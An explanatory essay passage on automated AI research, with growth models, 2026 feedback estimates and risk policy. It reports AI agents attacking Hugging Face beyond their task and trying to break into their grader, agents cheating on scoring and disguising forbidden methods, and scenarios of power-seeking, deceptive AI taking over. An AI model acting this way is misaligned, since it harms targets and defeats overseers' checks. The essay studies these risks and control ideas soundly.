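The main objection to a short gap is that AI research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

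How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let *L* be the amount of research labour and *C* the computing power for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight, research proceeds at the rate

(½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

If σ is 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. Ten times as much labour on the same chips then makes research only 2.4 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it 4.5 times as fast. As *L* grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero, and the rate approaches

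2^(σ/(1 − σ)) = 2^(0.7/0.3) ≈ 5.

Like the 1/(1 − *p*) limit on partly automated research, this limit applies no matter how many AI researchers there are. If research could speed up at most fivefold, the 95 years of remaining work would take at least 19 years.

But the ceiling is very sensitive to σ. It would be 2 if σ were 0.5 and 512 if σ were 0.9, and there would be no ceiling if σ were 1 or more.

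The figure of 0.7 comes from studies of labour and equipment in American manufacturing, which may be a poor guide to AI research. Extra workers can't make a machine press stamp many more doors, but AI researchers who are short of chips can test ideas on smaller models, stop failing experiments early, or spend longer working out which experiment would tell them most. No factory has ever had a thousand times as many workers on the same machines, so the studies also can't show what would happen at that extreme. Substituting researchers for chips might be easier than substituting workers for machines, or it might become impossible once researchers had learned all they could from small experiments.

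Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ directly in 2025, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their baseline model gave about 2.6, which means no ceiling. When they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models, they got roughly zero, which means extra researchers would add almost nothing without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

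The worked example also keeps computing power fixed, while the world's supply of AI computing has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Better software can also reduce the computing each experiment needs. Both help less if the experiments that matter keep getting bigger. The computing-power objection is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of a gap of a few weeks, but it isn't enough to show that the gap would be decades.

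### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Feedback can begin before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already contributes enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on this index.

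In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the ratio λ/β, which is assumed to be 1. A model gains roughly 6.5 points when software efficiency multiplies by 2.7. Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude, and models had gained 16 points since the company released its coding tool in February 2025. Sixteen gains of 9 percent compound to roughly a fourfold increase. The researchers conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but that it appears to be getting stronger.

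This conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. METR's findings imply that AI sped up Anthropic's progress only about 1.8 times, or less than 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. This is only a rough substitute, because METR measured the pace of progress instead of research effort, but it suggests the feedback would need to be about four times stronger. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks it would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger.

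Cunningham and colleagues also cite a higher estimate from Epoch AI, that software efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so the feedback would already have been strong enough.

An average since early 2025 may also hide a recent change. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff rated their productivity gain with the newest internal model at twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort doubled between two models less than five points apart, the gain per point would exceed 15 percent. But staff can feel twice as productive without the company's research doubling in speed.

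Early gains might run out as well. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches speeds up the harvest until those branches are bare. METR, however, saw no major shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. Infobae adds that METR has no confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

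The conclusion about 2026 doesn't contradict the forecast by Chan, Winter and colleagues, because they assume full automation, when AI's contribution would probably be much larger. But in Cunningham and colleagues' model, full automation would not guarantee acceleration. With older estimates of how much a more capable AI model is worth compared with more copies of a weaker one, their figures imply that AI researchers would have to account for at least half of research spending, and perhaps all of it, for progress to accelerate. If most of the money still went on experiments, progress could slow down even if a company replaced all its researchers.

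### Better at research, but at what else?

Even very rapid progress in AI research might not produce general AI quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" abilities, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only the narrow abilities. AI could therefore keep getting better at mathematics, programming and improving its own code while improving only slowly at messier work. They think this is more likely in the near term than rapid progress at everything.

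The loop may also stall if AI can improve only part of its own software. By Amdahl's law, progress would jump at first, but the part that AI couldn't improve would then limit it.

The argument for a short gap is that better algorithms might learn new skills from much less data. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, so a learner doesn't necessarily need millions of examples. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns efficiently and keeps learning while people use it. Today's models lack this continual learning. With it, AI could learn many ordinary jobs the way new employees do. This is the most plausible way for automated AI research to lead to general AI within months.

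A teenager has advantages that an algorithm might lack, including a body that evolved for moving around and years of practice using it. An automated researcher could try to replace some of that experience with simulations. These might be good enough for learning to walk or stack boxes, but less so for handling wet laundry or nursing a frightened patient, where small errors in the simulation would lead the system to learn the wrong behaviour. Developers would then need robots to practise with. A better algorithm can reduce the amount of practice needed, but the developers would still have to build the robots.

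Judgment is likely to improve faster in AI research than in fields like biology. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview beat human researchers at making AI research decisions 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. An automated laboratory could run experiments every day that produce more evidence about such decisions, but not about which biology projects will matter in ten years. A more efficient algorithm could learn more from the history of biology, but not the results of experiments that nobody has run.

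Money from AI products could help fill these gaps by paying for chips, robots and data collection. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic feedback to be slower than feedback through software, partly because someone has to build the things the money buys.

The gap between automated AI research and general AI depends on the standard for general AI. If the standard is an educated adult's performance on mental tasks, automated AI research could meet it almost immediately, since much of what AI lacked in 2025 was memory. Matching experts in every remote job would probably take longer, because companies would have to collect evidence of good work in fields that leave few records. If general AI must also do physical work, a gap of several years is likely even if software improves extremely fast, because factories would still have to make the robots and the robots would need practice.

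## What the order would mean for AI risk

Automating science before most ordinary work is probably the more dangerous order, because fewer people would have the chance to react, especially if automated research quickly speeds itself up. A few AI companies could have extremely dangerous abilities while most people's jobs have barely changed. If ordinary work is automated first, hundreds of millions of people will have seen what AI can do by the time it transforms science. But the same AI that automates science could also do safety research, which might make the science-first order safer than it looks.

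### Large leads and slow defences

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when it automates its research, and it then progresses four times as fast for a year. If the rival continues at the old pace, the company's lead grows to 42 months of ordinary progress (6 + 3 × 12). The company could use its new models internally without selling them, so customers and governments might know only about much older ones. Outsiders already depend on the companies for information. METR, for example, could study Anthropic's unreleased models only because Anthropic gave it access.

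A rival might not stay far behind for long, because employees change jobs and spies steal secrets. Leaks would stop one company from having all the power, but they would also spread any dangerous knowledge its automated researchers had produced.

Such knowledge may spread before anyone has a defence, because machines would produce ideas faster than most of the economy, still working at human speed, could respond to them. An automated mathematician might find a weakness in widely used encryption in an afternoon, but replacing the encryption would require updating a huge number of devices. Something like this may already be happening. In December 2026, eight companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, joined the US government in urging a rapid move to new encryption after recent advances in cryptography, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. The White House maintains that recent discoveries by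 AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The risk could be worse in biology, because people have to test and manufacture a vaccine before it protects anyone. One advantage of automating ordinary work first is that people could produce vaccines much faster if machines already did factory and delivery work. But attackers also need laboratory skill, and most novices in the 2025 virus trial could not complete the core tasks even with AI's help.

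### Dangerous without being general

Karnofsky argued in 2021 that AI able to automate science could have dangerous aims of its own, even if it was narrower than AGI. Developers would train it by rewarding results, as with AlphaZero, and might know very little about how it achieved them. In his example, the system tends to be rewarded when it gains control of more electric power, because technological progress often brings such control. It might start to pursue electric power for its own sake, and people might not notice the difference until the system was quite powerful. He compares this to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced many who care more about status or enjoyment.

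A system with such an aim would not need to be better than people at everything. It might defeat them if it could deceive them, break into critical computers or design better weapons, or if there were enough copies of it.

This argument applies only to systems that can carry out plans. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein and then stops. People could automate a lot of science with a collection of tools like it, and none of them would carry out a plan over months. But if Erdil and Barnett are right that research requires a great deal of agency, a system that completely replaced researchers would be able to follow a long plan, even if it couldn't do physical tasks such as folding laundry. Karnofsky also worries that people might use automated science to make bioweapons or robot armies, a danger that exists even if the systems have no aims.

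An incident in July 2026 suggests that agents can cause harm without general human-level ability. During a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he says that similar, less severe incidents have happened there too. These agents were far from general human-level AI. A month earlier, the best agent had finished about a fifth of the ordinary computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

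The attack did little economic damage and seems to have been connected to the test the agents were taking, so it is weaker evidence that AI systems will develop lasting aims like the one in Karnofsky's example. Amodei worries that equally badly behaved but more capable agents could do far more harm. He fears that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the whole internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely.

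### Machines that do safety research

Automating science early could reduce these risks if the machines also worked on making AI safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known faults of language models. These included deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each fault, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked as follows:

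1. Four agents surveyed the earlier research.
2. Five other agents each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A separate AI read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by copying answers from a stronger model.
3. Each agent used its method to train a small language model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program tested the trained model for the fault in three to five ways. It disqualified a method if the model had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
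5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any value is zero, so an agent could not succeed by fixing the fault on only some of the tests. A method that closed 50, 50 and 0 percent of the gap on three tests would score zero, although its ordinary average is 33 percent.

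For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

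However, Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. The scoring disadvantaged anyone with only one attempt. For three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the ability checks scored above zero.

They also found that agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. For faults with good tests, human guidance on methods apparently added little. But people had chosen the faults and the tests, as they had in Anthropic's earlier experiment on supervising a stronger model.

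The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden method. No method that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from cheating. They warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might tamper with the scoring.

In practice, companies would want an AI to make its more capable successor safe. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but the audit would have missed any faults other than those ten.

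### Whether safety needs more judgment

Safety research probably depends more on judgment than capabilities research does, so it benefits much less from making many attempts. A company looking for a better training method can try a thousand and keep the one that works. But to find out whether a system is safe, it has to think of failures that nobody has tested for, and missing one could be enough to cause a disaster.

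Feedback is often slower too. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study them. They worry that safety will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. Baig and colleagues, whose test found models worse than experienced researchers at judging safety proposals, give the example of detecting deception, which requires working out what a model believes and intends. No automatic test can confirm the answer.

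*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated safety research could fail even if the AI doing it has no wish to cause harm. The AI might not find a way to make the next system safe, but the company would at least know it had failed. Or the AI might produce convincing research with a serious error that neither people nor other AIs notice. The company would then release a dangerous system, believing it was safe. Bowkis and colleagues consider this likely enough to worry about because much safety research involves vaguely defined tasks that are hard for people to check. More automated research would not necessarily help, because copies of one model could all make the same mistake.

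This is a particular danger if AI companies automate their own research while machines still lack judgment. Capabilities could then improve at machine speed while people still had to answer the hardest safety questions.

Companies can partly compensate by moving people to safety work as AI takes over other tasks. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and plans to move more than 100 others. But if capabilities improved ten times as fast, 77 percent more human effort would not be nearly enough to keep up.

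### A scientist that only answers questions

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different way to get the benefits of automated science in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without pursuing goals. One part would produce theories to explain observations and assign each theory a probability. Another would use the theories to answer questions. If a doctor asked whether a patient would recover after taking a certain drug, it would give the probability, but it would not try to get the patient to take the drug.

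A Scientist AI could also act as a check on other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high.

The main objection is that useful research requires acting. Scientists learn by choosing experiments, running them and deciding what to do with the results. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AIs that act will outcompete AIs that only advise, partly because AIs that act can choose which data to collect and learn from what happens. A programmer could also easily turn an adviser into an agent by writing a short loop that prompts the AI for the action that would best achieve some goal, carries out that action and repeats.

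Bengio's proposal partly answers this objection, because the AI could estimate how much people would learn from each possible experiment and let them decide which ones to run. How much this slows research depends on the field. If each round of a biology experiment takes four weeks, a person can spend an hour approving the next round with little delay. If an AI company runs thousands of short experiments a day, requiring a person to approve each one would slow the research enormously. A Scientist AI would therefore be least competitive in AI research, where companies are under the most pressure to automate.

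The objection is weaker against using a Scientist AI to check agents, because the Scientist AI wouldn't have to do the research itself. But it would have to predict harm accurately, including kinds nobody has seen before, so undetected errors would be a problem too.

### Disruption that everyone can see

In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett predict that AI's early effects will be spread across the economy and obvious to most people. They expect several waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale before AI causes explosive growth or major medical advances, so they think it is wrong to assume that public opinion about AI will stay much the same until then.

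Automating ordinary work first would also give companies, courts and regulators practice at handling AI failures. They would have dealt with thousands of minor ones before anyone built a machine that could replace scientists. But by then the economy might depend on AI so heavily that governments couldn't easily switch it off. An AI with dangerous aims would also do more damage if AI systems already ran warehouses and power stations.

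Even if everyone can see the disruption, governments may not adopt good policies. People who lose their jobs may demand income support or limits on replacing workers, but neither would affect what a company does with an unreleased model. Governments also worry about falling behind other countries. InfoCom reports that President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules.

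### Calls to slow automated AI research

AI companies' staff began asking for government help before any mass unemployment. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They believed that automated research might improve AI faster than people could learn to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say that anyone should slow down yet.

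Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown now. He thinks earlier calls made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth studying for these dangers. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn how to prevent it. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether the companies keep their safety promises.
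2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026). By December both companies had given evaluators access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that neither gave them the same access as employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

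On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. CNA reports that in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also aim to have board committees review compliance by the end of January 2027.

Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its provisions, including mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and government authority to block unsafe models. The proposal most relevant to automated research would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic will wait only 14 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic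 looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

A waiting period would have little effect now, but could matter a great deal if research became much faster. If it takes *c* days to develop each new model and the company then waits *w* days, the pace falls to

*c* / (*c* + *w*)

of what it would have been, assuming that no work on the next model happens during the wait. If development takes 180 days, a 14-day wait slows progress by about 7 percent. If automated research shortens development to 14 days, the same wait halves the pace, and a 90-day wait cuts it by 87 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime.

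*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, while Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Other lawmakers have proposed measures aimed at automated research. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that adds AI self-improvement to its list of catastrophic risks. It also describes proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research. These reports would help most if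 science is automated first, because the public would have few other ways to learn about the speedup.
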